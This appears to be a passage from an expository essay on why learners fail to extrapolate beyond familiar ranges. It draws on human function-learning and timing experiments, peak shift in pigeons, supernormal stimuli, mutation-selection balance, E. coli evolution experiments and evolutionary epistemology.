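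Unlike tomorrow's weather, the forces on a given arrangement of atoms have one correct answer, which a quantum-mechanical calculation provides, so averaging over possible outcomes can't justify a model's underestimate. Having one answer also makes the error easier to fix, because researchers can choose an arrangement far from equilibrium, calculate its forces and add it to the training data. For the simple spring, one accurate force at a displacement of 0.3 would be enough to find the correct stiffness. A real material needs more examples, but if the model underestimates most of its forces by a similar proportion, a small number may correct much of the error.

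## How people and animals judge values outside their experience

Psychologists can test people much as researchers test networks, by teaching them a relation over the middle of a range and then asking about both ends. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) did this in *Extrapolation* with 108 students, who learned how the amount of an invented substance affects a person's arousal.

Horizontal bars on a screen showed the amount of the substance on a scale from 0 to 100 and arousal on a scale from 0 to 250. In each of 200 training trials, a student saw an amount, predicted the arousal and then saw the correct answer. All the training amounts lay between 30 and 70. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 for amounts inside the training range, 15 for amounts between 1 and 29, and 15 for amounts between 71 and 99.

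Each student learned one of three relations: a straight line (y = 2.2x + 30), an exponential curve that rises quickly and then levels off, or a parabola (y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12) that peaks in the middle of the range.

By the end of training, the students' predictions were off by an average of 2.4 on the 250-point scale. For new amounts inside the training range, the average error was 3.2. Errors were larger outside the range, but most students' predictions went well beyond the responses they had learned, in roughly the right direction.

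### Straight continuations of curved relations

The students' answers for the parabola were much closer to a straight continuation than to the curve. The table compares the true values at the two most extreme test amounts with the values on a line that touches the parabola at the edge of the training range. The students' averages leave out seven of the 36 who learned this relation, because those seven didn't extrapolate at one or both ends.

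| Amount | True value | Straight continuation | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 63 |
| 99 | 10 | 80 | 81 |

The exponential curve and the parabola both bend downward, so a tangent line lies above the curve on both sides of the point where they touch. This explains why the students' predictions for these two relations were too high at both ends. A pull toward the middle would instead have made the predictions for the exponential curve too low at the high end.

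The straight-line relation is harder to explain, because students who had learned a linear rule should have extended it correctly, but their predictions were too low at both ends. DeLosh and colleagues propose a model called EXAM, which stores associations between amounts and responses and computes a slope only when making a prediction. For a new amount, it finds the closest training amount and retrieves the associated response. It then calculates the slope between neighbouring examples, multiplies it by the difference between the new amount and the training amount, and adds the result to that response.

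EXAM's responses start at zero and rise toward the correct values during training. The outermost examples have neighbours on only one side to reinforce them, so the responses to them can still be slightly too low when training ends. Suppose the two lowest training amounts are 30.5 and 36, and the response to 30.5 is 2 points too low while the response to 36 is correct. The slope between them is then too steep, and the prediction for an amount of 1 is 12.7 points too low. At the high end, the same 2-point error makes the slope too shallow, and the prediction for 99 is also 12.7 points too low.

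This account is plausible, but the model fitted the low end of the straight line less well than the rest of the data. The response scale may also have contributed at the high end. The correct answer for 99 was 247.8, and the bar stopped at 250, so a student could overshoot by only 2.2 points but undershoot by far more.

### What averages and training scores hide

Of the 36 students who learned the parabola, 29 extrapolated at both ends, and some followed the curve very closely. Five extrapolated only at the low end. The other two didn't extrapolate and gave nearly flat responses on each side, as a learner that copies its nearest example would. These differences did not appear in training or in the tests inside the range, so accuracy on familiar amounts did not predict how a student would respond beyond them.

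DeLosh and colleagues also varied the number of different training amounts (8, 20 or 50) while keeping the total at 200 trials. This had no reliable effect on accuracy inside or outside the training range. This result is consistent with the experiments on networks, in which filling in the middle of the range often did little to improve predictions beyond it.

In a second experiment, 24 students learned nearly the same parabola with a different story, about a growth hormone and plant height. The instructions told them to learn each pair of values and did not mention any underlying relation. The students' predictions outside the range were nearly identical to those in the first experiment.

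When people extend a relation beyond the examples they learned from, they may rely on what they already knew. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral thesis by Byun (1995), reports that people tended to do this even after they had learned the training relation very well.

### A preference for rising lines

*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) treats these expectations as a prior over functions. A learner starts with a probability for each possible function, lowers the probability of functions that fit the examples badly, and predicts with an average of the functions weighted by these probabilities.

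They show that this is mathematically equivalent to a Gaussian process. Suppose the learner considers only straight lines, y = a + bx, and its prior gives a and b independent normal distributions with a variance of 1. The outputs at two inputs x and x′ then have a covariance of

1 + x × x′

Under this rule, distant outputs stay related, so the predictions keep rising or falling instead of returning to the average, as they did for the squares. Rules and similarity are here two descriptions of the same calculation, although they had seemed to be competing explanations of human learning.

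Lucas and colleagues combined four types of function, with prior weights of 8 for rising lines, 1 for falling lines, 0.1 for parabolas and 0.01 for other smooth curves (about 88%, 11%, 1% and 0.1% of the total). They based these weights on how easily people learn each type, so the weights describe a human preference but don't explain where it came from.

The table gives the correlation between several models' predictions outside the training range and the average predictions in the experiment by DeLosh and colleagues.

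| Model | Straight line | Exponential | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian process, one relation | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.513 |
| Gaussian process, several local relations | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.957 |

The version with one relation did badly on the parabola. The most successful version could assign different parts of the data to different relations, for example a rising line on the left and a falling line on the right. Lucas and colleagues had reason to allow this, because people in other experiments sometimes answered as if two overlapping lines, rather than one curve, had produced the data.

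EXAM still had slightly higher correlations, but its parameters were fitted separately to the training data for each relation, whereas the Gaussian processes used the same settings throughout. The correlations may also overstate the accuracy of all the models, because a model whose predictions were always half the students' answers would have a correlation of 1.

Stronger evidence for the preference comes from a 2007 experiment by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, which Lucas and colleagues describe. Each participant learned a relation from examples, and their answers became the examples for the next participant. Each chain of participants began with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points. The chains tended to end at a rising line through zero, whatever the starting data. Each person's answers reflect both the examples and that person's expectations, so over many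 steps the expectations replace the original information.

People's preference for lines through zero may also explain part of their error on DeLosh's straight line, which has a value of 30 at zero. Bending the line toward zero would make their predictions too low at the low end. It would not make them too low at the high end if people also preferred a line that matches the top of one scale to the top of the other, as they did in the chains.

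Despite preferring straight lines, people can learn other relations. Lucas and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned repeating patterns, though with difficulty, and extrapolated along curves. None of these results establishes whether people are born expecting straight lines or learn to expect them from a world where many relations are roughly straight over short distances.

### Why accurate judges still pull toward the middle

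In function learning experiments, people predict one quantity from another. When they instead estimate a single quantity, such as the duration of a sound, their answers are pulled toward the middle, so they tend to overestimate the shortest durations in a set and underestimate the longest.

This can be a sensible response to noise. Suppose that durations in an experiment follow a normal distribution with a mean of 800 milliseconds (ms) and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and that a person's internal measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 50 ms. The best estimate under squared error is a weighted average:

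estimate = w × measurement + (1 − w) × 800

w = 100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8

A measurement of 1,000 ms gives an estimate of 960, and a measurement of 600 gives 640. If the noise doubles to 100 ms, w falls to 0.5 and the estimates become 900 and 700. A person who knows that the measurement is unreliable should rely more on the usual range.

The table shows typical errors (the root of the average squared error) when the noise is 50 ms.

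| True duration | Measurement alone | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ms | 50 ms | 40 ms |
| 1,000 ms | 50 ms | 57 ms |
| All durations together | 50 ms | 45 ms |

The weighted average is better overall but worse for values more than 150 ms from the mean, much like the ideal weather forecasts described earlier. *Predictive Coding of Multisensory Timing* (2016) notes that this kind of averaging helps when the environment is fairly stable but produces biases when it changes.

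Jazayeri and Shadlen (2010) tested the explanation by asking six people to reproduce short time intervals. Two flashes marked the start and end of an interval, and the participant pressed a key when they thought the same amount of time had passed since the second flash. Each participant practised with one range of intervals until performance was stable, usually for about 500 trials, and then did two more sessions. They repeated this with two other ranges.

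The three ranges overlapped, and 847 ms was the longest interval in one, the middle of another and the shortest in the third. If the pull depends on experience, participants should respond differently to this interval in each range. To see how large the effect could be, suppose the measurement noise is 10% of the interval, or about 85 ms, and a participant measures 847 ms. The participant should rule out durations that never occur in the current range and average the rest.

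| Range of intervals | Position of 847 ms | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 494–847 ms | Longest | About 779 ms |
| 671–1,023 ms | Middle | 847 ms |
| 847–1,200 ms | Shortest | About 915 ms |

In the short range, for example, values above 847 ms are impossible, so only the lower half of the bell-shaped distribution around the measurement remains. The average of that half is 0.8 standard deviations, or 68 ms, below 847 ms.

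The participants' responses shifted in this way, toward the middle of whichever range they had been practising. The shift was also larger for longer intervals, as the Bayesian explanation predicts, because measurements of longer intervals are noisier. At 1,200 ms, noise of 10% is 120 ms, and the best estimate in the long range is about 95 ms too low.

Jazayeri and Shadlen compared three ways of turning a measurement into an estimate. The first ignored the range, so it could not produce the shift. The second chose the most probable duration, which in the example would be 847 in all three ranges. It underestimated the participants' bias. The third took the average, as in the table, and matched both their bias and the variability of their responses. When the researchers fitted this model to only the short and long ranges, it predicted the responses in the intermediate range equally well.

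Only six people took part, but each completed many trials, and the within-person comparison is convincing. The comparison doesn't show that the brain explicitly calculates probabilities. Jazayeri and Shadlen point out that people might instead learn directly which response suits each measurement, as a regression does. Two rhesus monkeys that performed a similar task also showed biases consistent with the Bayesian calculation, so the effect doesn't depend on language or formal education.

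The result applies only to the ends of a range that people have experienced, because the experiment did not test participants on intervals outside a range after they had adapted to it. A participant who treated those intervals as strictly impossible could never report one, however clear the measurement. But the participants adapted to each new range within a few sessions, so their expectations were not fixed.

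### One million on a line to one billion

People can't experience a billion of anything the way they experience a one-second interval, and they know such quantities mostly through words and numerals. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked American adults to mark the positions of large numbers on a line. On a metre-long line from one thousand to one billion, one million should be about one millimetre from the left end.

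About half the participants placed numbers roughly correctly. Nearly all the others put one million about halfway along the line. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* reports that about 35% followed this pattern and notes that the samples were not large.

Landy and colleagues found that the participants who placed one million halfway between one thousand and one billion spaced other numbers evenly within each half, as if the line were two separate lines joined at one million. The halfway answer alone could also mean that people perceive numbers on a logarithmic scale, where each multiplication by ten covers the same distance. One million is halfway on that scale because it is a thousand times one thousand and a thousandth of one billion, but the numbers within each half would not be evenly spaced. The table compares the two explanations.

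| Number | Correct position | Logarithmic scale | Two even halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 thousand | 0.05% | 45% | 25% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 67% | 50.5% |
| 500 million | 50% | 95% | 75% |

Landy and colleagues suggest that these people treat "thousand", "million" and "billion" as evenly spaced items in a list, like one, two and three. They understand that 500 million is about halfway between one million and one billion, but they put one million in the wrong place. People who guessed near the middle for every unfamiliar number would also put one million there, but they would not space the numbers evenly within each half.

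Landy and colleagues also gave participants imaginary political situations in which a policy did little to solve a problem. People who had placed one million near the middle tended to be more optimistic about such policies than people who had placed it correctly. For example, a programme that cuts 10 million from a deficit of 10 billion reduces it by 0.1%, but someone who thinks a million is about half a billion may consider that substantial progress.

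Other evidence suggests that the symbols are a source of difficulty. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) asked adults to place numbers written in unfamiliar formats on a number line. Their answers looked logarithmic, even in ranges where people usually place ordinary numerals correctly. The quantities were no larger or harder to imagine, so a curved pattern on a number line isn't enough to show that someone has a curved mental scale for quantity.

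The range that people handle well also grows with experience. *Are Books Like Number Lines* describes earlier findings that second-grade children place numbers evenly and accurately between 0 and 100, but are less precise and less confident between 0 and 1,000. As children gain experience or receive corrections, they space numbers evenly over larger ranges.

Adults can improve too. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students had a mean error of 11.73 mm at the million scale and 22.87 mm at the billion scale. After an activity in which they answered questions and received feedback, their errors at the two scales were comparable. A separate activity that only showed them a linear representation made no significant difference.

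The comparison used students from different semesters, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and placing a number more accurately on a line does not prove a better understanding of a billion objects. But the improvement is hard to explain if people have a fixed inability to handle such numbers. The students improved without seeing a billion of anything, apparently because they got feedback on how familiar numbers relate to unfamiliar ones.

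### Pigeons that prefer a colour they were never rewarded for

Animals sometimes respond more strongly to an unfamiliar, exaggerated signal than to any signal they have learned, an error in the opposite direction from the pull toward the middle.

The psychologist Harley Hanson demonstrated this with pigeons in 1959. He rewarded them for pecking at a key lit at 550 nanometres (nm), a yellowish green. Some pigeons also saw a second wavelength, between 555 and 590 nm depending on the group, and got no reward for pecking at it. Hanson then tested all the birds on a range of colours without rewards.

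Pigeons trained only on the rewarded colour pecked most at 550 nm. Pigeons also trained on an unrewarded colour generally pecked most at a shorter wavelength, often around 540 nm, which they had not seen in training. This shift away from the unrewarded colour is called peak shift.

An older theory by the psychologist Kenneth Spence explains how it can happen. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded signal and spreads to similar ones. Lack of reward creates a tendency not to respond, which spreads in the same way. Suppose both tendencies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 nm, and the second is half as strong and centred on 560 nm. The response is the first tendency minus the second.

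| Wavelength | Tendency to respond | Tendency not to respond | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 540 nm | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 545 nm | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 550 nm (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 560 nm (unrewarded) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The bird's tendency to respond is slightly weaker at 545 nm than at 550 nm, but its tendency not to respond is weaker by a larger amount. The bird therefore responds most strongly to a colour it has never seen.

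Spence's theory correctly predicts the direction of the shift but not the strength of the response. Subtracting one tendency from another can only lower the response, and in the example the maximum falls from 1 to 0.64. But Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their preferred colour than birds trained without an unrewarded colour pecked at theirs. Training on the difference must therefore also have increased the overall rate of pecking, which subtraction doesn't explain.

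### Supernormal stimuli

The biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues described similar errors in animals' untrained behaviour. An oystercatcher, a shorebird, may try to sit on a model egg much larger than its own instead of a normal egg. Newly hatched herring gulls peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, but they peck more at a thin red rod with white bands. Biologists call such signals supernormal stimuli because they are more effective than the natural ones.

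In the early 1990s, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used small artificial neural networks to study how these preferences might arise. The networks had to respond to images of long-tailed males of one species and not to other images, including males with shorter tails. The researchers trained them by making random changes to the weights and keeping the networks that did best, rather than by gradient descent. Some of the networks responded most strongly to tails longer than any they had encountered.

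For example, suppose a network judges species from tail length alone, and its output is a sigmoid. It has learned to give 0.1 for a tail of 3 cm, which belongs to another species, and 0.9 for a tail of 6 cm, which belongs to the species it is trained to recognize. The sum inside the sigmoid rises by 4.4 over those 3 cm. At 9 cm it is another 4.4 higher, so the output is 0.999. Training did not correct this response because it included no examples of tails that were too long.

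The output barely changes between 6 and 9 cm, but even this small difference matters if a female compares two males and chooses the one that produces the stronger response. In a network that takes images as input, a longer tail may also cover inputs that had little effect during training. The response then depends partly on the arbitrary weights of those inputs, so networks with equally good training results can respond most strongly to different tail lengths.

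Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda later used networks to connect supernormal stimuli with peak shift. They argued that the response to an unfamiliar stimulus depends on how the sense organs represent it. Different wavelengths of light excite different combinations of cells in the eye, so a colour far from the training colours has little in common with them and the response fades. A louder sound or a larger object tends to excite the same cells more strongly or to excite additional ones, so the response can keep rising well past the training examples.

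This resembles the earlier contrast between ReLU networks given larger inputs and image networks given unfamiliar ones. It also explains how supernormal responses can be consistent with the pull toward the middle. Someone estimating a duration can err in either direction, and the familiar range limits the estimate on both sides. An animal telling its own species from another only needs to respond more strongly to signals on one side of a boundary. If it rarely or never meets exaggerated signals in nature, neither experience nor natural selection does much to weaken its response to them.

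The artificial networks were far simpler than a bird's brain, so they show only that ordinary learning or selection could produce supernormal responses, not that every real case arose this way. Birds might instead prefer large eggs because larger eggs within the natural range were more likely to hatch. The pigeons provide better evidence about learning because Hanson controlled which colours they were rewarded for. Groups trained with different unrewarded colours did not differ systematically in ancestry, so the differences between their preferences must have come from training.

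## Evolutionary explanations of failure at the extremes

Hanson's pigeons acquired their colour preferences through training, but animals also inherit expectations, and the evolutionary account is about these. It belongs to evolutionary epistemology, which Gontier and Bradie describe as a field that treats knowledge as something that evolved in every species.

### Lorenz's hoof and fin

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that the mind supplies the forms of space, time and causality in advance, rather than learning them from experience, and that experience would be impossible without them. In his 1941 essay *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology*, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz accepted that these forms come before an individual's experience but argued that they have a natural origin.

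A horse's hoof is suited to the steppe before the foal is born, and a fish's fin is suited to water before the fish hatches. Lorenz thought the brain was a similar organ, whose way of ordering the world evolved as the species coped with its surroundings. He rejected the view that offspring inherit what their ancestors learned.

Lorenz also thought that our inborn ideas of space, causality and substance fit the world only well enough for survival. He compared them to a newspaper photograph, which looks fine from a distance but turns into dots under a magnifying glass. He argued that these ideas similarly break down in nuclear physics and wave mechanics, where research demands finer detail. Even counting is approximate, because no two apples are exactly equal. Lorenz concluded that "two plus two equals four" fits real apples less well than the same sum in millions, because the differences between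 apples average out in large numbers.

In the photograph comparison, the size of the dots explains failures with very small things. People struggle with galaxies and with speeds close to that of light because these fall outside the edges of the picture.

Lorenz based his view that species differ in their inborn equipment on watching animals. A water shrew learns its paths by rote, as a series of movements. If someone removes an object it usually jumps over, it becomes disoriented, runs back and tries again, like a child interrupted while reciting a poem. It doesn't cut across even where two loops of its path almost touch, whereas a rat soon finds such shortcuts. Lorenz suspected that people overlook equally simple solutions to their own problems. But these observations are about how an animal represents space, and don't test how it copes with unusual sizes.

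### The mesocosm and Middle World

In *Mesocosm and Objective Knowledge* (1984), the physicist and philosopher Gerhard Vollmer used the name "mesocosm" for the world of medium dimensions that human perception and intuition fit. In his view, people cannot picture what lies outside the mesocosm, but they can still learn about it through theory.

Dawkins's Middle World covers much the same range, but he emphasizes usefulness more. A rock is mostly empty space, but seeing it that way wouldn't help an animal whose hands can't pass through it. Dawkins suggests that if our ancestors had lived among atoms, we would see rocks as mostly empty. He extends the idea to probability, arguing that people don't live long enough to need an intuition for extremely rare events.

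Dawkins also expects each species' model of the world to depend on how the animal lives. A monkey needs to represent branches in three dimensions, while a water strider, an insect that lives on the surface of ponds, needs only two. A bat and a swallow both catch insects in flight, so he expects their models to be similar even though the bat uses echoes and the swallow uses light.

An inherited model might sometimes help an animal extrapolate correctly beyond the conditions that shaped the model. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane guessed that a dog could rank two fatty acids, caproic acid (six carbon atoms) and caprylic acid (eight), by molecular weight from their smells. Dawkins adds that a dog might then be able to imagine the smell of capric acid, which has ten, much as a person can imagine a trumpet playing one note higher than they have ever heard. This is speculation, but it shows why ancestral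 conditions alone don't determine where an animal will fail.

### When a gene is rarely needed

Population genetics can make the idea more precise. Suppose a gene helps an animal cope with a condition such as extreme cold. Let u be the chance per generation that a working copy of the gene mutates into a broken one, and let s be the proportion by which a broken copy reduces the number of offspring when the condition occurs. Let f be the fraction of individuals the condition affects, or the fraction of generations in which it occurs.

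If a share q of the copies in the population are broken, mutation adds about u(1 − q) to that share in each generation, and selection removes about fsq(1 − q) on average. The two balance when

q = u/(fs)

With u = 0.00001 and s = 0.1, this gives:

| Fraction of generations in which the gene matters (f) | Share of broken copies (q) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% |
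| 0.0001 or less | 100% |

In the last row, selection is too weak to keep up with mutation, so the population eventually loses the function.

The formula assumes that the population is large, so chance has little effect, that the gene does nothing else useful, that broken copies never mutate back, and that one broken copy is enough to cause harm. If an animal is harmed only when it inherits two broken copies, the balance is the square root of u/(fs), which is 1% when f is 1 and 32% when f is 0.001.

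Reaching the balance also takes time, very roughly 1/(fs) generations. That is 10 generations when f is 1 but 10,000 when f is 0.001, or about 250,000 years for people. Conditions may change before a rarely used gene reaches its predicted state.

A rare condition can still preserve a gene if it is severe enough. If a disaster kills every carrier of a broken copy once in 1,000 generations, mutation raises the share of broken copies from zero to only about 1% before the next disaster. If each disaster instead reduced carriers' fitness by 10%, the share would settle near 10%.

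The fraction f plays much the same role as data density. Just as rare examples carry little weight in the average loss, a condition that occurs in 0.1% of generations contributes 0.1% as much to selection as one that always occurs. In both cases, a large penalty for errors can partly make up for rarity. But an unused ability decays because its genes keep mutating when selection doesn't act on them, whereas a trained network that is no longer learning doesn't lose abilities this way.

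A bigger problem with applying the formula to atoms and galaxies is that it describes the loss of an ability that ancestors once had, and presumably no ancestor of ours had an intuitive grasp of atoms to lose. To explain why such an ability never appeared, suppose that it would improve reproduction by s when needed but reduce it by c in every generation, perhaps because it required extra brain tissue. It would tend to spread only if fs were greater than c. With f = 0.001 and s = 0.1, any reduction above 0.01% would be too large, and with f = 0 any reduction would be. This simple comparison supports the idea of Middle World better than the mutation formula does.

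Treating s as a fixed number is also a simplification. Chu and Zhang (2021), in *Consequences of mutation accumulation for growth performance*, measured the growth of ten genotypes of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* on six food sources at ten temperatures. At higher temperatures, the effect of accumulated mutations was more likely to depend on the food source. A mutation can be nearly harmless under one set of conditions and harmful under another.

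### Bacteria kept at 37 °C

Researchers can control the conditions in which bacteria evolve, although they can't rerun human evolution at a different scale. In a long-running experiment led by Richard Lenski, twelve populations of *E. coli* grew on glucose at a constant 37 °C, so the equivalent of a model's training range included only one temperature.

Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001) measured how fast the bacteria grew at other temperatures after 20,000 generations of evolution at 37 °C. The bacteria generally grew faster than their ancestor between 27 and 39 °C but tended to grow more slowly at 20 °C and at 41 to 42 °C. The improvement extended ten degrees below the temperature at which they had evolved, possibly because better use of glucose helps over a wide range of temperatures.

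The decline has two possible explanations. One is a trade-off, in which mutations that improve growth at 37 °C directly impair it at other temperatures. The other is that functions needed only at other temperatures decay because selection no longer preserves them, as in the formula. Some of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates than the rest, which helped the researchers compare the two explanations.

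| | Trade-offs predict | Decay predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of losses | Early, when adaptation is fastest | Steady accumulation | Mostly early |
| Populations with high mutation rates | No greater losses | Greater losses | No greater losses |

Decay also seems too slow to have produced similar early losses in most of the populations. A typical *E. coli* gene acquires a mutation roughly once every ten million generations, so the chance of a mutation becoming established in an unused gene over 20,000 generations is about 0.2%. Even if an ability depended on 100 such genes, the chance of losing at least one would be only 18%.

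The dispute between trade-offs and decay is less settled for the ability to use different foods. In *Consequences of Evolutionary Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper (2000) examined how well the same populations could use 93 substances, and he and Lenski attributed most of the losses to trade-offs. Leiby and Marx (2014) measured growth directly after 50,000 generations and found fewer losses and some gains. They favoured decay because the losses were more common in populations with high mutation rates. Both groups may be right, since losing heat tolerance and losing an enzyme for an unused sugar need not have the same cause.

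Not every unused ability declines. Sleight, Wigginton and Lenski (2006), in *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli*, froze and thawed evolved bacteria and their ancestors once a day. Each cycle killed an average of 54% of the evolved bacteria and 34% of the ancestors. At those rates, 2% of the evolved bacteria and 13% of the ancestors would survive five cycles. All twelve evolved populations had become more sensitive to these cycles, yet they survived prolonged freezing about as well as their ancestor. They had evolved without either stress, so the value of f doesn't explain why only one tolerance declined.

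Adaptation does not always involve a trade-off. In *An Experimental Test of Evolutionary Trade-Offs During Temperature Adaptation*, Bennett and Lenski (2007) tested 24 lines of *E. coli* at 40 °C after they had evolved for 2,000 generations at 20 °C. Their fitness fell by 9.4% on average, but only 15 lines showed a clear loss and one improved. The lines that adapted best to 20 °C did not lose more fitness at 40 °C.

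How well the ancestor was already adapted to the laboratory may matter too. *Temperature affects the repeatability of evolution in the microbial eukaryote Tetrahymena thermophila* reports that in *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, adapting to a lower temperature slightly improved growth at a higher one. In *E. coli*, it often reduced growth at the higher temperature. The *Tetrahymena* strains had recently come from the wild, so their early evolution improved growth under laboratory conditions in general. The *E. coli* experiments started with bacteria that had already adapted to the laboratory for 2,000 generations.

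These experiments support the premise that a narrow ancestral environment can limit inherited abilities at both extremes. But they are only indirect evidence about minds, because bacterial growth depends on chemistry and involves nothing like intuition.

### Evolving for conditions that haven't occurred yet

Natural selection can only favour what helps at the time, but the organisms it produces may still succeed in new conditions, just as a network trained only on past examples can predict well for new ones. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) used simulated organisms to test when evolution produces organisms that generalise this way.

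Their organisms resembled insects with four body parts, each made up of four traits. Each part had two useful states, such as wings present or absent. Eight combinations counted as targets, and the organisms evolved toward only three of them, one at a time. Genes set the embryo's starting pattern, and a network of links between genes turned it into an adult. Fitness measured how closely the adult matched the current target, from 0 to 1. An adult that fully matched 12 of the 16 traits and had the opposite of the other four would score 0.75.

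A mutation survived only if it immediately raised fitness. After the simulation, the researchers kept the links, gave the network random starting patterns and counted which adults it produced. The result depended on how often the target had changed during the 24 million generations.

| Generations between changes | Adults produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One form, unlike any of the three targets |
| 40,000 | The three targets and, less often, three new forms from the eight |
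| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

When the target changed every two generations, each body part took its most common state. Suppose there are three parts, and each of three targets lacks a different one. Each part is then present in two of the three targets, so the best compromise has all three parts and matches none of the targets. Neural networks that return the best constant answer for unfamiliar inputs make a similar compromise.

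No rate of change led to all eight forms. When the target changed every 20,000 generations, the organisms at first got better at producing both the three past targets and the full set of eight. Later they kept improving on the past targets but got worse on the full set. This is overfitting, and it resembles the trade-off in the bacteria, where further adaptation to familiar conditions also reduced performance elsewhere.

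Kouvaris and colleagues then tried three remedies from machine learning. Adding random noise to the targets delayed the overfitting but did not prevent it. Penalizing links in proportion to their squared strength kept performance on the full set from getting worse. Penalizing them in proportion to their strength worked best, and the organisms learned to produce all eight forms.

Removing a link of strength 0.1 saves 0.1 when the cost is proportional to strength but only 0.01 when it is proportional to the square of strength, so the first cost tends to eliminate weak links. In this simulation, weak links mostly connected different body parts and reflected which three targets had happened to occur, while strong links held each part together. Removing the weak links let the parts vary independently. However, when the researchers nearly doubled the cost, evolution learned nothing useful from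 the targets.

Organisms that had evolved with noise or costly links also adapted faster to the eight targets when the researchers fixed their links and let only the starting patterns evolve. Without the cost proportional to link strength, the organisms could not reach one of the eight targets.

*Evolutionary Connectionism* argues that selection on developmental links is equivalent to a kind of learning from correlations. If selection repeatedly favours two traits together, fitness improves when a mutation makes one trait promote the other. A neural network learns the same kind of association when it strengthens connections between units that are active together.

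The simulation shows that evolution without foresight can prepare organisms for new conditions, but every new target combined familiar parts in a new way. In the video experiments described earlier, networks also handled new combinations better than new values. Because each trait had fixed limits, the simulation could not test whether organisms selected for short wings would be ready to grow much longer ones. The best remedy also depended on the body parts being independent, which the researchers had built into the targets.

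### Evolution and training as blind fitting

Hasson and colleagues see the same process in evolution and learning, which they call "direct fit". It repeatedly adjusts many parts according to results, without needing to discover the rule behind the data. They argue that people mistake the outcome for elegant design. They estimate that each cubic millimetre of the brain's cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections, which gives it plenty of capacity for direct fit.

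Hasson and colleagues illustrate the idea with FaceNet, a face-recognition network that converts each image into 128 numbers. During training, it learned to place images of the same person close together and images of different people farther apart. It trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, and later scored 95% to 99% on standard tests. According to Hasson and colleagues, such broad and dense data let the network handle nearly any new face by interpolation.

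One evolutionary explanation is that neither evolution nor learning needs a special ability to extrapolate. Each succeeds by covering most of the conditions that will matter, and fails outside them. On this view, a face-recognition network trained without East Asian faces should do worse on those faces, as people often do with faces from groups they rarely see. A network trained on only about 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows, should also perform more like a human.

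The comparison explains why natural selection and training can produce similar failures, but it leaves out a difference in capacity. The human brain has more than 100 trillion connections, while the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits. That is less than one bit for every 16,000 connections. Natural selection therefore can't adjust each connection separately, as training can in a model. It has to act through compact rules for how the brain grows and learns.

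A compact rule cannot store many separate cases, so it has to rely on regularities. Some of these may hold far outside ancestral conditions, and others won't. The simulated insects did best when links carried a penalty, which also suggests that evolution sometimes generalises because it has to use few resources. This weakens the claim that evolution works only by interpolating between past cases. Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that direct fit does not yet account for some kinds of high-level thinking.

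### Extremes missing from ancestry and from experience

Our difficulty in picturing atoms supports the evolutionary and learning-theoretic accounts equally, because atoms are absent from both ancestral and present-day experience.

Dawkins gives the example that people find it hard to believe a heavy object and a light one would hit the ground together without air resistance. He suggests that animals that had evolved in a vacuum would expect it. But people also grow up seeing leaves fall more slowly than stones, so they may have learned this intuition rather than inherited it. His description of intuition as "schooled in Middle World" could refer to a lifetime of learning as easily as to evolution.

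Even if evolution is the obvious source of a newborn brain's inductive bias, as a defender of the evolutionary account can reply, that does not show that the bias favours medium sizes or that later experience can't override it.

### How much an ancestral story predicts

An evolutionary explanation of how well people do something predicts very little if it would work equally well for the opposite result. If people are bad at a task, it is easy to suggest that their ancestors never needed to do it, but if they turned out to be good at it, someone could suggest that the skill grew out of an ability their ancestors did need.

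The mutation formula doesn't solve this problem by itself, because researchers rarely know the ancestral values of f and s. If 10% of the copies of a gene are broken and u is 0.00001, the condition might have occurred in one generation in 1,000, with a broken copy reducing fitness by 10%, or in one in 100, with a reduction of 1%. Someone who chooses f and s after seeing the result can fit the formula to almost any outcome.

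Comparing species makes the account easier to test. Lorenz proposed working out the limits of simpler animals first, since nobody can examine human thought from the viewpoint of a more capable mind. Researchers could also test Dawkins's claim that bats and swallows represent space similarly despite their different senses. If it is true, it would support the idea that a species' way of life shapes its model of the world. Predicting a species' abilities before anyone has measured them would be a stronger test.

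In evolution experiments, researchers choose the ancestral conditions, so they know the population's history. Even then, as the results for freezing showed, knowing that an ability was unused isn't enough to predict whether it will decline.

### How people reached quantum theory

People have worked out quantum theory, which describes the behaviour of atoms with great accuracy, so evolution can't have made atoms impossible to understand. Lorenz allowed for this, because he thought people could outgrow the inborn forms of their thought. He pointed out that physicists had replaced the visible experience of light with a concept of waves that nobody can picture.

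Dawkins likewise distinguishes mathematical understanding from intuitive understanding. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared the accuracy of quantum theory's predictions to measuring the width of North America to within a hair's breadth, but also said that anyone who thinks they understand the theory is mistaken.

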